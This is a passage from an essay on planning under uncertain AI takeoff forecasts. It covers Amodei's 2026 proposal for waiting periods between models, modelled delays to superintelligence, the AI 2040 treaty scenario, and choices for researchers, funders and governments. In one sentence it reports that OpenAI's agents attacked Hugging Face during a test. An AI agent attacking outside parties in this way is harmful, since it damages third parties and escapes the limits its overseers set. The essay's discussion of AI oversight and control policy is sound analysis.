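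The response also has to take effect before the takeoff ends. If a government needs eight months to act after a trigger, and the trigger comes three months into an eleven-month takeoff, the government acts just as the takeoff ends. It could set an earlier threshold and accept more false alarms, or pass the necessary laws in advance so that acting takes only weeks. Lifland told AXRP that his team wants to be ready to change its work near an intelligence explosion, because it is hard to predict what will be most useful then. That flexibility is valuable, but a small team can change direction much faster than a government.

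### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's advice to choose plans that suit many futures, instead of basing life decisions on the *AI 2027* timelines model, applies equally to forecasts of takeoff speed. Someone who leaves a degree, spends their savings or decides against having children because of such a model could lose a great deal if it is wrong.

The reply is that refusing to plan also relies on a forecast. A student who ignores forecasts of a fast takeoff and trains for a ten-year career is predicting that the career will still exist. A ministry that waits for better models is predicting that they will arrive before the takeoff. In the AXRP interview, Lifland disagreed with nearly all of titotal's arguments about the value of this kind of modelling.

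A plan that suits every future may not exist. Someone who expects takeoff within three years might take a government job immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend five years on a doctorate. A compromise between these two plans could be worse than either.

Each side is right about some decisions. A person using a weak model should consider a wider range of probabilities. If the same action is best throughout that range, the model's faults are no reason to delay. If the best action changes within the range, as it does between A and B, titotal's caution is more important, especially when the action is hard to reverse. For example, taking a year's leave from university to work on AI safety is much safer than dropping out, because the student can return. A plan that depended on the exact date would also need frequent rewriting, since Kokotajlo moved his medians earlier by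 about a year and a half in a single quarter of 2026.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Two plans from 2026 show how expectations about takeoff affect decisions. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

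*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. The principle most relevant to takeoff is that a company would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days and might lengthen that later. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and promised to wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then.

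The legislative proposal also contains triggers. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could extend the waiting period, or stop the training or release of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. On these figures, the 60-day wait would provide about a third of the extra year that Amodei hoped for, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about a tenth.

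The result depends on the takeoff model, which could be wrong about how much a new AI model speeds up research. Besides adding delay, the waiting period is meant to give people time to examine each AI model before it helps build another. But a plan that relies on an extra year or two for safety research would need much more than this waiting period.

Others thought the proposal too weak for the danger it describes. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks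 is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Like programme C, some of the plan would be worthwhile even if takeoff turned out to be slow. For example, The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay.

### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, describing what it thinks should happen rather than what it expects. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which both countries jointly regulate advanced AI, so each can take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

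The plan's ten-year delay is counted from the date when superintelligence is forecast to arrive without an agreement. If that date is 2045, an agreement to hold superintelligence back until 2040 would not delay it, though the inspections might still help build trust. If a fast takeoff were about to begin, the agreement would be far more valuable, but governments would have less time to negotiate it.

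A detailed story is more useful for making a plan than for estimating a probability. While the team was still writing the scenario, Lifland told AXRP that the format forced them to work out the rules and what each government would try to do. He also said that the scenario would show the American government acting as the team hoped, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. The story is therefore not evidence that governments will cooperate.

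In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that the scenario seemed to assume American leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. They also said it left out the possibility that the government would take over the AI companies, which they thought had strong political appeal. A plan's value depends partly on how likely people are to adopt it. If a treaty would cut risk by 10 points but has a 5% chance of happening, working on it reduces expected risk by at most half a point, and by that much only if the work creates the entire 5% chance. Working on a rule that would cut risk by 1 point and has an 80% chance reduces expected risk by up to 0.8 points.

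### Choices for a researcher

A single researcher cannot divide their time among many programmes, and doesn't need to, because other people are working on the problem too. They can instead look for the programme where one more person would add the most. Suppose the field already spends 80% of its effort on A and 20% on B, with the same square-root returns as before. At a probability of 0.38, an extra person on B would achieve about 1.7 times as much as an extra person on A, even though A is the better programme for an organisation that can fund only one. Personal skill can also change the choice, since someone excellent at treaty law and mediocre at machine learning should probably not train as a machine-learning engineer.

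Skills that are useful in several scenarios are more valuable when the forecast is uncertain. Learning to measure AI capabilities, for example, would be useful both before a fast takeoff and during a slow one. For people new to forecasting, Lifland recommends critiquing an existing forecast or developing a point missing from it. Either project takes little time and doesn't commit them to a particular view of takeoff.

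### Choices for a funder

Funders have the most to gain from splitting because they can spread their money and change direction. A funder could give long grants to institutions that take years to build, and shorter grants with fixed review dates to work whose value depends on a fast takeoff. It could also pay for the measurements that others need to check their triggers. The signpost in the running example was worth only about 0.01 points to one organisation, but dozens could use the same result.

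Keeping money in reserve lets a funder respond to new evidence, but it is also a bet on a slower takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a funder that needs six months to approve a grant might still have most of its reserve after the important decisions have been made. Approving some emergency grants in advance would reduce that risk.

### Choices for a government

Governments have powers that researchers and funders lack, but they act slowly and their mistakes affect everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a stronger measure, a bill from U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

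The choice between these measures depends on more than the chance of a fast takeoff. A permanent ban could prevent the most harm if superintelligence is near and nobody can make it safe, but it would also forgo the most benefits if AI can be made safe. Reporting rules and independent evaluators have smaller downsides and help show which of these is true, so a government can adopt them before deciding how likely a fast takeoff is. It can also pass a law that allows stronger action once specified evidence appears.

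The software feedback loop matters most when a government chooses what to restrict. If chips limit progress, restricting the chip supply could slow a takeoff considerably. If the loop is strong, companies could keep improving their software on the chips they already have, so the government would also need to limit their use of AI in research. Neither possibility is remote with the model weight at 0.35, or at 0.25 after a disappointing year, so a government that wants to be able to slow a takeoff should prepare both kinds of control.
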